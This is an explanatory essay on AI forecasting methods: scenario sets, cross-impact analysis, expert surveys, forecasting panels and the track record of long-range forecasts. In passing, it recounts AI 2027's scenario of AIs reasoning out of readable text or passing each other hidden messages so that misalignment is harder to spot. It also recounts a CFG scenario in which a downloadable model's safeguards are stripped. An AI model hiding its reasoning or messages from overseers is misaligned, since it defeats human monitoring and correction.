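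### Sets of scenarios

Another approach is to write several stories that differ in a few chosen ways. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, built such a set between August 2024 and April 2025.

For *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, CFG started with 25 factors that could shape the future of AI, such as a public backlash or a chip shortage. It kept nine that were as independent of one another as possible and turned each into a yes-or-no question. Examples include whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold, and whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, sign a binding agreement that restricts the most powerful models. Nine such questions have 2^9, or 512, possible sets of answers. Foresight researchers call this technique morphological analysis, and GO-Science also used it for its 2030 scenarios.

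CFG then looked for pairs and triplets of answers that it could rule out. For example, it ruled out an escalating US-China AI race without automated AI research, because it doubted that governments would treat AI as a national security priority without the rapid gains such research brings. Each excluded pair removes a quarter of the combinations, and each excluded triplet removes an eighth. Excluding two pairs and one triplet with no questions in common would leave 252 of the 512 combinations.

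CFG left out futures in which powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, though it accepted that such futures weren't unlikely. It thought that misuse mattered more to policymakers, and it wanted a manageable number of scenarios. A future's absence from the set therefore doesn't necessarily mean that CFG judged it improbable.

CFG grouped what remained into about ten types and drafted each type year by year, with feedback from 20 outside experts. Some of the feedback changed the scenarios. For example, CFG had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but experts suggested that the rivals might settle into a long standoff, so it wrote both endings. CFG considered giving the scenarios probabilities but decided not to, because it wanted policymakers to take each one seriously.

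CFG's *The future of AI* presents five scenarios with two endings each. They differ mainly in how fast AI improves and whether one developer or many lead, although CFG says it hasn't defined these two dimensions precisely. In the slowest scenario, "Plateau", the leading company bets on an enormous training run in 2027. In one ending, the new system is only slightly better, investors lose interest, and AI becomes an ordinary, useful tool. In the other, the training run succeeds and a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download. A research collective then breaks that model's safeguards, and hackers use the uncensored versions to automate their attacks.

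CFG covers the calm ending, from mid-2027 to early 2029, in a single chapter. The violent ending lasts only a few months longer but takes up five chapters. The same team wrote both endings about nearly the same years, so the difference can't come from how far ahead they were looking. The calm ending has few events because CFG was forecasting a world in which AI changes slowly.

### Letting events change each other's odds

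CFG either allows or rejects each pair of answers. Cross-impact analysis, which Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised in the 1960s, uses probabilities instead. The forecaster lists events, gives each a starting probability, and fills in a table of how much each event would raise or lower the chance of every other. A computer picks an event at random, draws a random number to decide whether it happens, adjusts the remaining probabilities using the table, and moves on to another event. After thousands of runs through the list, the forecaster can see how often each event happened and which ones tended to happen together.

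This invented example has three events, which for simplicity come in a fixed order. A forecaster gives a devastating AI-driven cyberattack a 40% chance. She gives an international treaty on AI a 50% chance if the attack happens and a 10% chance if it doesn't. She gives superintelligence by 2040 a 30% chance if there is a treaty and a 70% chance if there isn't.

The overall chance of a treaty is 0.4 × 0.5 plus 0.6 × 0.1, or 26%. The chance of superintelligence by 2040 is 0.26 × 0.3 plus 0.74 × 0.7, or about 60%. One possible story has an attack, then a treaty, and no superintelligence by 2040. Its probability is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 14%. If she had treated the three events as unrelated and multiplied their overall probabilities, she would have got 0.4 × 0.26 × 0.4, or about 4%. The story is more than three times as likely as that because each event makes the next one more likely.

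The drawback is the number of guesses. Ten events require 90 judgments about how one affects another, and twenty require 380. The table also covers only pairs, so it misses cases where two events together have an effect that neither would have alone. Someone writing a single path avoids most of this work, because they only have to ask what follows from the events they have already chosen.

### Why a detailed story is unlikely to come true

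Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has a 90% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that all ten happen is 0.9^10, or about 35%. With twenty steps it is about 12%, and with ten steps at 80% each it is about 11%. A scenario can therefore be plausible at each step and still be improbable as a whole, which is known as the conjunction problem. Adding a detail can't make a scenario more likely, even though it makes the scenario easier to picture.

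*AI 2027* has far more than ten steps. In February and March 2027 alone, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model, OpenBrain's researchers find a way for AI to think without writing its thoughts down as text, and the company automates all of its coding. Adding dates makes the scenario even less likely, since coding might become fully automated in 2029 instead. Kokotajlo and Lifland admit in *AI 2027* that "much of this is guesswork".

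Any single detailed account of the next few years is improbable, including one in which very little happens. That isn't much of an objection to a scenario presented as one possibility among many. It becomes a serious problem when a reader treats the scenario as the forecast, or when its conclusion depends on every step.

A scenario's ending often doesn't depend on every step, so readers have to check which steps it needs. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance but four could fail without changing the outcome, only six have to happen, and their combined chance is 0.9^6, or 53%. *AI 2027* applies this reasoning to the step in which AIs think without text. It says that if companies don't adopt that technique, something else may have much the same effect, such as AIs learning to pass each other hidden messages in harmless-looking English. But it also says that AIs could possibly go on reasoning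 in mostly honest, readable English, in which case people could spot a misaligned AI much more easily and the story would be a good deal more optimistic.

### What the detail is for

The main defence of this detail is that it gives people something definite to disagree about. Kokotajlo and colleagues wanted concrete predictions, and public objections to them, so that people could look back years later and see who had been right. They planned to give out thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios. Their chapter on late 2026 includes $35 billion of revenue for OpenBrain that year, 38 gigawatts of power for AI worldwide and a protest of 10,000 people in Washington. Anyone can compare these with what happened, whereas a forecast that says only that AI will be "transformative" within a decade or so can't be checked in 2026. Alexander already credits the scenario with predicting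 the rise of coding agents in early 2026.

Details also help people find where they disagree. In the comments on Plan A, one reader objected that it would fail if researchers found a learning algorithm so efficient that superhuman AI could run on modest hardware, and he thought they probably would. Another replied that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on a lot of computing power, so small laboratories were unlikely to make such a discovery. Their general argument about whether the plan could work had become a question about how algorithms improve, which researchers can study now.

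A scenario that depends on a condition is much harder to check. Nearly everything in Plan A after the late 2020s assumes a deal between the US and China. If the two governments never make one, there will be no way to check the $1.6 million dividend it describes for 2035.

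## How do surveys and forecasting panels reach dates decades away?

Survey and panel organisers ask many people for a few numbers each, instead of building a forecast from equations or a story. They then use statistics to turn the answers into curves that can run past the end of the century.

### Three answers per person

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field four times since 2016. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the October 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They contacted people who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals the year before, offered them $50 each, and received 2,778 replies, a response rate of 15%. The main question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that science would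 continue without major disruption, and to judge what would be feasible rather than what people would adopt.

A random half of the respondents gave the probability that this would happen within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. (For other milestones the longest period was 50 years. The 40 was a mistake in an earlier survey, which AI Impacts kept so that the rounds would stay comparable.)

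Either way, each person supplied three points, and a curve needs a value for every year. Grace and colleagues filled in the rest with a gamma distribution, a family of lopsided curves in which the probability of arrival t years from now is proportional to

t^(k−1) × e^(−t/θ)

The number k controls the start of the curve. If k is above 1, the yearly probability starts near zero and rises to a peak; otherwise it falls from the first year. θ controls how slowly the probability declines in the later years. Both numbers are chosen separately for each respondent to bring the curve close to their three answers.

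### What the fitted shape adds

A hypothetical respondent gives the milestone a 15% chance of arriving within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. The table compares three curves that match her answers to within three percentage points. One is a gamma curve with k = 1 and θ = 58. Another is a log-logistic curve, a standard alternative with a tail that shrinks more slowly. The last is a gamma curve scaled to level off at 80%, which would suit someone who sees a 20% chance that the milestone never arrives.

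| Years from 2023 | Her answer | Gamma | Log-logistic | Gamma with 20% for never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15% | 16% | 15% | 17% |
| 20 | 30% | 29% | 30% | 31% |
| 40 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 80 | None | 75% | 70% | 69% |
| 120 | None | 88% | 80% | 76% |
| Date of 90% | None | 2156 | 2255 | Never |

The choice of curve makes little difference up to 2063. The respondent gave no answers beyond that year, so her 90% date could be 2156, 2255 or never, depending on which curve the analyst chooses.

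Using the gamma formula also means assuming that, far enough out, the hazard rate (the chance that a milestone arrives in a given year if it hasn't already) settles near 1/θ, which here is about 1.7% a year. Nobody asked the respondents whether a milestone that hadn't arrived by 2150 would still have the same chance of arriving every year after that.

People in the other half of the sample gave a 90% date, so for them the formula supplies only the last tenth of the probability. The problem is worse for milestones that people expect later. In the 2023 survey, the 50% date for machines that can take over every occupation was 2116. The respondents who worked with fixed years gave no answers for years after 2073, so their part of the curve between 2073 and 2116 is entirely extrapolated.

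A gamma curve eventually reaches 100%, so it can't represent an answer of "never". When a respondent wrote "never" or "infinity" instead of a number of years, Grace and colleagues entered 100,000,000 years. They found that the exact value made no difference to the results. In the earlier 2022 round, they instead used the largest number any other respondent gave.

### Averaging people who disagree

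In the last step, Grace and colleagues averaged the curves by taking the mean of everyone's cumulative probabilities for each year. For the task question, this gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

Averaging alone can produce an empty period. If half the respondents are certain of 2030 and the other half are certain of 2090, the average curve jumps to 50% in 2030 and then stays flat for sixty years. This curve looks like the forecast of someone very unsure about the date, even though every respondent is certain. Real samples contain both individual uncertainty and disagreement between respondents. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) compared the two in a separate group of AI experts and found that each accounted for roughly half of the variation in the forecasts.

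The mean also gives a few sceptics a lot of influence over the far end of the forecast. Suppose five people put the chance of a milestone by 2100 at 100%, 98%, 95%, 90% and 12%. The median is 95%, but the mean is 79%, which leaves 21% for later or never, and more than four fifths of that 21% comes from one person. AI Impacts' re-analysis, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, uses the median instead, and shades the range covering the middle half of the individual curves to show how far people disagree.

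Readers can easily misjudge how much respondents disagree from the original charts. Grace and colleagues drew a band around the average curve, and it is narrower for 2023 than for 2022. They explain that the larger sample gave a more precise estimate of the average opinion, and that respondents had not moved closer together.

### How much the wording matters

The two ways of asking the task question gave very different dates. Respondents who named years for fixed probabilities reached 50% after 17 years, and those who gave probabilities for fixed years reached it after 34. The combined figure was 24 years, or 2047. Fixed years also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022, so the difference is unlikely to be a fluke of one sample. An arbitrary choice by the survey's designers can therefore move the date by 17 years, which makes it hard to treat 2047 as a precise estimate. Grace and colleagues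 count such effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts.

The 69-year gap between the date for all tasks and the date for all occupations is stranger. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to take over every occupation at about the same time. The gap exceeded sixty years in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, and Grace and colleagues don't know why.

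Sarma and colleagues describe the later date as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. But the occupation question also included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so their description doesn't fit the wording, although some respondents may have thought about adoption anyway. The order of the questions may have had some effect. Before dating the automation of all occupations, respondents dated four specific ones (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last. Someone who has just pictured the hardest case will probably give a later date. Another difference is that only the task question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption.

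According to the re-analysis by AI Impacts, the survey's earlier date, from the question about tasks, has been reported far more widely than the later date, from the question about occupations. The re-analysis combines the two questions into a single estimate, which at least prevents readers from choosing the date they prefer.

Grace and colleagues also estimated a date in a third way, by asking researchers how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If an area had covered half the distance in ten years, it would reach human level in another ten at the same rate. The median projection was 19 years, much closer to the 24 years from the task question than to the 93 from the occupation question. This only weakly supports the earlier date, because AI could match people in most research areas and still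 fail at some tasks.

The respondents know a lot about AI, but few specialise in forecasting its progress. Only 7.6% said they had given "a great deal" of thought to when machines would reach this level, and the median respondent spent about 16 minutes on the whole survey.

### How far the dates have moved

| Answers collected | 50% date, all tasks | 50% date, all occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | Late 2130s |
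| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The task date barely changed in the six years to 2022, then became 13 years earlier in just over a year. Adding venues to the survey doesn't explain the shift. The 2022 survey covered only two of the six venues included in 2023, but researchers from those two gave almost the same task date in 2023 as the rest.

Nearer milestones moved much less. For the 32 narrower tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel, the 50% date moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Proportion may explain part of the difference. If researchers decide that everything will take a third less time, a milestone three years away moves by one year, and one 39 years away moves by 13. A change of mind that hardly affects near dates can therefore move distant ones by decades.

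AI Impacts collected the survey answers in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports that 2,052 people replied out of 19,874 addresses, and that 1,580 remained after the organisers removed people invited by mistake. The organisers think researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which the survey draws its names. The 2042 date is best read as the view of a mostly academic field at the end of 2024, and the earlier rounds give little reason to think that it has stayed the same since.

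### A panel that forecasts its own verdict

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the panel that Murphy and colleagues describe. Every month it surveys AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records), and in some rounds members of the public. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked panelists to date AGI in two steps. They first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year they would expect this to happen, if it happened at all.

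In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gives an 80% chance of agreement before 2100 that AGI has been achieved and, if that happens, a median date of 2050. The superforecasters' medians are 80% and 2047.

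The date of 2050 is a conditional forecast. "Experts expect AGI by 2050" suggests a 50% chance by then, but multiplying the two answers gives something lower:

| By the end of | If the panel agrees before 2100 | Multiplied by 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

On this reading, the overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, since 0.8 × 62.5 is 50. That happens around 2057 if the conditional probability rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. Because of the condition, the forecast gives no dates after 2099, whatever panelists expect in the next century.

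The multiplied figures are only rough, because the two medians can come from different people. In a panel of three, for example, one member might give agreement before 2100 a 90% chance and, if it happens, a 30% chance that it happens by 2050. The second might answer 80% to both questions, and the third 50% to both. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the members' own chances of agreement by 2050 are 27%, 64% and 25%, with a median of 27%. A proper calculation would multiply each person's answers first and then combine the results.

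The panelists are also forecasting a vote. A panelist could doubt that a system is AGI and still be confident that most colleagues will call it that, or think that AGI has arrived years before a majority agrees. The Forecasting Research Institute revised an earlier report and its forum post *Introducing LEAP* after readers pointed out that it had presented forecasts of what panelists would say as if they were ordinary probabilities.

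### Dates beyond the end of the scale

On Metaculus, a website that pools its members' forecasts, a date question has an earliest and a latest date, and either end can be open. Members spread their probability between the two dates and can put some of it beyond an open end.

When a scale ends with an open range such as "after 2060", panel members don't say how the probability they put there is spread over later years. If together they put 30% there, the forecast still gives a median, but not the date by which they see a 90% chance. If they put more than half there, the median is known only to fall after 2060. If the scale has a closed end, members have to fit all their probability inside it, including any they would have liked to put later.

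This avoids the false precision of a fitted curve but leaves the later decades blank, starting wherever the question writer chose to end the scale. Quoting only the median hides that blank. The Metaculus median for general AI fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025, as Grace and colleagues note, but neither date shows how much probability lay beyond the end of the scale.

### Why the questions thin out

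Surveys and panels can only date events that someone has asked about. Respondents to the 2023 survey gave 33 of its 39 narrower tasks at least an even chance of being feasible within ten years, so a chart of the results is crowded up to 2033 and sparse afterwards. Most of the tasks were things people could already picture a machine doing, such as assembling LEGO from instructions or building a website that takes payments. It is much harder to describe a task that will still be an interesting test in 2060.

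The highlights of the institute's spring 2026 round have a similar gap. The median expert expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the next dated capability is AGI in 2050. The years between are empty because the highlights include no milestone of intermediate difficulty, not because the experts forecast stagnation.

Question writers have good reasons to ask about the near future. Someone has to be able to settle each question, which is easiest if it refers to an existing test, but Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release. Forecasters also learn more from questions that resolve soon. The panel's question about METR's time horizon at the end of 2026 had a relevant new measurement before the survey closed, whereas nobody can score a forecast for 2050 for a long time. Sarma and colleagues complain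 that the field has too few resolved forecasts and suggest tournaments on intermediate milestones. These would help people judge the forecasters but would probably worsen the imbalance between near and distant questions.

Some organisers ask about later years, usually without asking for a date. The Forecasting Research Institute's panelists rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale of technologies, and the experts on average gave a 35% chance that its importance will be comparable to electricity's. In another round, reported in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, they forecast deaths in 2050 from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, which killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. They expected 500,000 deaths a year if AI progress up to 2030 is rapid and 1.65 million if it is slow. Questions like these work because someone already collects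 the statistics. The answers show a lot about the consequences experts expect from AI, but they add no new AI milestones to the 2040s.

Grace and colleagues asked about more distant milestones by counting from an event instead of from today. They asked how likely it was that AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions two years after machines could do every task better and more cheaply, and again thirty years after. The median answers were 10% and 60%. If the starting event happens in 2047, as the survey estimates, the typical respondent leaned towards expecting AI to become vastly better than humans at all professions between 2047 and 2077. This milestone isn't on the survey's chart because the question had no calendar date.

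## How quickly does accuracy fall with distance?

Until the 2040s arrive, we can judge how much to trust forecasts about them only by checking old forecasts about other subjects and the few AI forecasts whose dates have passed.

### Why old forecasts teach so little

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Open Philanthropy, 2019), Luke Muehlhauser looked for the track record of forecasts made ten or more years ahead and concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from them.

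Many old forecasts are too vague to judge. One from 1964 predicted that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without giving a level of accuracy. Another from the same year predicted that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. It is unclear whether a program that does well on IQ tests but can do nothing else would qualify.

Precise forecasts can be hard to check too. A 1967 forecast put the US population aged 14 and older at about 232 million in 2000, but the two available sources give different figures, and one counts only people aged 15 and older. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities. If half of a person's predictions come true, that is a good result if they were 50% sure of each, but a poor one if they were 90% sure. There is seldom a simple baseline for comparison, so a high score may only mean that the questions were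 easy.

Muehlhauser also complains that hardly anyone running these exercises planned to check the results, so forecasters had little incentive to be accurate. He adds that few studies could show which methods had helped, and that it was unclear whether lessons from one kind of question would apply to another.

A new study of about 400 old forecasts, commissioned by Open Philanthropy, had another problem because it treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. For example, a 1975 forecast described the antennas that deep-space communication stations would have in 1985. The study marked it wrong by 13 years because the stations already had those antennas in 1972.

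Muehlhauser found reason to doubt the popular claim that expert forecasts are no better than chance after five years. The claim comes from research that the psychologist Philip Tetlock published in 2005. In that research, experts' forecasts for one or two years ahead captured about 16% of the variation in outcomes, and longer forecasts, mostly three to five years ahead, captured about 13%. Accuracy was low at both distances but fell only slightly between them.

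### Twenty-five years of slow politics

Tetlock had also collected some 25-year forecasts, the last of which came due in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reported how they turned out.

In 1988, 13 people estimated the chance that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, backed by a test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. Another 34 people did the same in 1997, and also estimated the chance of changes to national borders, including secessions, over the same periods. Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly but do change. Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions ended in a change.

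Each forecast's Brier score is the squared difference between the probability it gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the event happened, a forecast of 90% scores 0.01 and a forecast of 10% scores 0.81. The baseline in this table is an imaginary forecaster who knows what share of the countries will change, but not which ones, and gives every country that share as its probability.

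| Average Brier score | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: other forecasters | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: baseline | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other forecasters | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: baseline | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

Scores get worse with distance partly because more countries change over a longer period, which also makes the baseline's score worse. Comparing forecasters with the baseline is therefore more informative than looking at raw scores. At 25 years, the nuclear specialists' error was still only half the baseline's. The border forecasters' error was about two thirds of the baseline's at 5 and 10 years but almost nine tenths at 25, so they had lost most of their advantage.

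The same contrast appears in another measure, how often forecasters gave a higher probability to a country where the event happened than to one where it didn't. Guessing gives 50%. In a reply to commentators, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), Tetlock and colleagues put this figure at 98% for nuclear specialists at 5 years and 97% at 25. For borders, it fell from 86% to 75%.

Their explanation, which they credit to the political scientist Daniel Treisman, is that some subjects have more regular causes. A country needs certain materials and skills to build a bomb, and its leaders need a reason to want one. A specialist can check these conditions country by country. Borders change in too many ways for a similar list of conditions to help much.

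The evidence is thin. The nuclear results rest on 15 specialists and three countries that changed status (India, Pakistan and North Korea). The forecasters spent about a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of 10 percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues also admit to choosing questions that the forecasters had a reasonable chance of answering well.

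A single surprise could have reversed some of the results. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that nuclear weapons would be used in combat within ten years. Proliferation specialists put it at 5%, and the others put it at 13%. No such attack happened, so the specialists scored better, but they would have scored worse if one had. Forecasts of the first human-level AI have the same weakness, since they concern one event with no earlier cases to count.

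If an event has a 20% chance of happening in the next five years and the risk stays constant, its chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. The study also found that most people who started at 10% or more raised their estimates for longer periods by less than this calculation gives. Someone who makes this mistake with an AI milestone will put too little probability on the distant years compared with the near ones.

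### The error formula for technology trends

There is far more data on technology costs, because many of them are recorded every year. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) calculates how fast the error of a trend forecast should grow with distance and compares the result with the history of 53 technologies.

They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

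y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

The drift, μ, is the average change per year, and n(t) is a random shock with variance K². The shocks accumulate, so after an unusually bad year the cost continues from its new level and does not tend to return to the old trend line.

The forecaster doesn't know μ, so she uses the average of the last m yearly changes and extends it t years ahead. Her forecast can then go wrong in two ways. The t shocks still to come each have variance K², which adds up to K²t. Her estimate of the drift is also off, because it is an average of m past changes that each contained a shock. The variance of such an average is K²/m. She multiplies her estimate by t, which multiplies the variance by t² and gives K²t²/m. Past and future shocks are independent, so the two variances add:

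error variance = K² × (t + t²/m)

Farmer and Lafond derive the same expression in their appendix. Estimating K as well raises the expected squared error, measured against the estimated K, by a factor of (m − 1)/(m − 3). With seven years of data, the factor is 1.5 at every distance, so it doesn't change how fast the error grows.

With seven years of data, the formula gives these values:

| | 3 years ahead | 20 years ahead |
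|---|---|---|
| Future shocks, t | 3 | 20 |
| Error in the drift, t²/7 | 1.3 | 57.1 |
| Total variance, in units of K² | 4.3 | 77.1 |
| Standard error, in units of K | 2.1 | 8.8 |

The standard error is about 4.2 times as large at 20 years as at 3. At 3 years, 70% of the variance comes from future shocks, but at 20 years, 74% comes from not knowing the drift. The two sources contribute equally when the forecast looks as far ahead as the data go back.

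Suppose a quantity doubles every year and is about as noisy as the price of hard disks in Farmer and Lafond's data (K = 0.3). One year's growth is 0.69 on the logarithmic scale. The standard error is 0.62 at 3 years, a little less than one year's growth, and 2.6 at 20 years, almost four years' growth. So if the forecaster expects the quantity to reach some level in 20 years, the date is typically off by about four years.

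That error is small compared with Eli Lifland's 80% interval for AGI, which was almost sixty years wide. Unless AI progress is far noisier than hard-disk prices, random variation around a steady trend explains little of that width. Most of it must come from doubts the formula leaves out, such as whether the trend will continue and what level of capability would count as AGI.

### How well the formula did

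Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by forecasting from each point in the past as if later years were unknown. This gave them 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each fitted to only five yearly changes. The errors grew with distance at about the predicted rate, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The main reason seems to be that good and bad years tend to come in runs, which the simple formula ignores. A version that allowed for this matched the data well. Beyond 11 years, costs tended to fall somewhat more slowly than forecast, although few series were long enough to test this.

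The choice of technologies probably makes the method look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that hadn't improved by a statistically significant amount, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster at the time couldn't have known which ones to drop.

A different kind of trend wouldn't have helped much. Wright's law predicts cost from the total number of units produced so far instead of from the date. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that Wright's law did only slightly better than extrapolating from the date. When one method was badly wrong, the other was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. Agreement between two extrapolations of the same history is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

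### When a trend breaks

The formula assumes that the drift, μ, will stay the same as it was over the past m years. When a trend breaks, this assumption fails. Past data then give a good estimate of a drift that no longer applies, and the resulting error grows in proportion to distance. If the drift keeps changing, the squared error can grow faster than t², as Farmer and Lafond note.

AI has already had one such break, around 2024, when the doubling time of METR's task time horizon fell from about seven months to about four. Over three years, a seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 35 and a four-month one by 512, a gap of almost four doublings. Over twenty years the gap is about 26 doublings. A forecast that extended the old trend would have been too low, and a slowdown would cause the opposite error.

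Farmer and Lafond's data include breaks in the trends, but they found these weren't large or common enough to make forecasting useless. They were forecasting the costs of existing products, though. An AI forecaster also has to guess what level of computing power or test performance would amount to the milestone, and they can't work that out from a longer history of the trend.

### Early dates for human-level AI

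The roboticist Hans Moravec made this kind of guess in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He estimated that matching the human brain would take 10 trillion operations a second, and that a $1,000 personal computer would reach that speed by 2030. He expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years, or by 2038.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that by 2029 a machine will pass the Turing test, which means conversing so well that judges can't tell it from a person. In 2011 Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050.

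These dates once looked extreme, but they now fall within the range of mainstream forecasts. Legg's median is close to the dates that the AI Futures Project gives. All three men give dates well before 2042, the date in the latest survey of AI researchers, and 2050, the date given by the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. None of this shows that the three are right, since the main dates haven't arrived, and when they do, people may still disagree about whether a given system qualifies.

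The hardware Moravec forecast arrived more than a decade early. By 2017 a graphics card that cost about $700 could do roughly 11 trillion operations a second, but human-level AI had not arrived with it. Moravec had extended the hardware trend cautiously, but his figure for the computing power needed to match the brain was a guess, and he raised it tenfold within about ten years.

We also can't estimate the accuracy of early forecasters from these three, because people still quote them on account of their dates not having been proved wrong. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in 1985 they still couldn't. A fair record would have to include everyone who published a date, and even then the result would depend entirely on when a single event happens.

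### How AI 2027 is doing

Forecasts of the next few years are easier to grade. The AI Futures Project has compared *AI 2027*, its April 2025 scenario, with what has happened since. For each quantity, it divides the real change by the change in the scenario. If a score was supposed to rise by 20 points and rose by 15, the real pace was 75% of the scenario's.

The group's estimate was about 65% on the predictions for 2025. In August 2026 it gave a range of roughly 70–90%, depending on which quantities it included and how it combined them. The two results aren't quite comparable, because the later one left out some of the old predictions about benchmarks and computing power. The group graded its own predictions, but it published the comparisons, so anyone can redo them.

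The predictions about events had mixed success. The group thinks the scenario was largely right about coding in early 2026. In the mid-2026 chapter, China's government merges the country's AI projects and makes computing power a priority, which doesn't seem to have happened. The worst numerical miss was public attention to AI, which hadn't grown at all in the survey the group chose to measure it.

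A forecaster can use the pace to adjust near-term dates. The AI Futures Project would expect an Automated Coder in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 at 60%. The same adjustment moves the scenario's superintelligence, which arrives 32 months after publication, to spring 2028 at 90% of the pace and to early 2029 at 70%.

The second calculation is much less trustworthy because the predictions graded so far mostly extend existing trends, while the later ones depend on AI greatly speeding up AI research. A good grade for 2025 and 2026 is evidence that the trends continued, but it is little evidence about whether that speed-up will happen.

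### Panels that expected too little

*AI 2027* overestimated the pace of AI progress, but forecasting panels have mostly underestimated it. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at Berkeley, commissioned professional forecasters to predict scores on AI benchmarks. They expected the best system to solve about 13% of a set of competition mathematics problems by June 2022. The best system actually solved about 50%.

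The Forecasting Research Institute got a similar result over three years. In 2022 it asked superforecasters and subject experts when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The median forecast was 2035 among superforecasters and 2030 among experts. AI systems reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance, and the experts had given it 8.6%. Across this question and three benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of about 10%, and the experts about 25%.

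These misses are a reason to doubt a panel that expects slow progress on a benchmark over the next few years, but a weaker reason to change the panel's date for AGI. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that developers can target, while the AGI questions cover nearly every kind of office work. The four benchmarks in the 2022 exercise also overlap. Three of them test mathematics or general knowledge, and the same advances in language models raised the scores on all of them, so the four misses are weaker evidence than four independent ones would be.

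### A few years, and not decades

The AI forecasts that people have been able to score looked one to three years ahead. There are enough of them to correct a forecaster's consistent errors over that distance. For example, someone who writes scenarios like *AI 2027* might make the next few years of the timeline a third longer, and someone who relies on panels might move benchmark dates earlier.

No comparable evidence exists for twenty-year AI forecasts. The current era of AI began around 2012, when neural networks started to win image-recognition contests. Since then there have been seven separate two-year periods for testing forecasts, one ten-year period and no twenty-year period. The long records are of forecasts about nuclear proliferation, borders and product costs. They show that forecasts can keep some skill for decades where causes are regular and trends are stable, but AI forecasters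 don't know whether AI meets those conditions.

Farmer and Lafond's formula still gives a useful minimum for how much a forecast's range should widen. A forecaster who extends seven years of data should have a range about four times as wide for 2046 as for 2029, even if the trend never breaks. If her 2046 range is narrower than that, she needs another reason for confidence about the 2040s, such as a physical limit that progress can't pass.

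## How does uncertainty about dates make later years look empty?

A forecaster can list every milestone she expects, give each one a sensible probability for every year, and still produce a chart whose later years look empty. When a milestone's date is uncertain, its probability is spread over many years, so each year gets only a small share. And if a milestone will probably happen by 2035, the chance that it first happens in 2036 is small.

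### One forecast, term by term

Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast of when an AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks shows both effects. He made it around the start of 2026, when the current American presidential term had about three years left. In a March 2026 essay for Forethought, Toby Ord divided the forecast by presidential term, and the table starts from his division.

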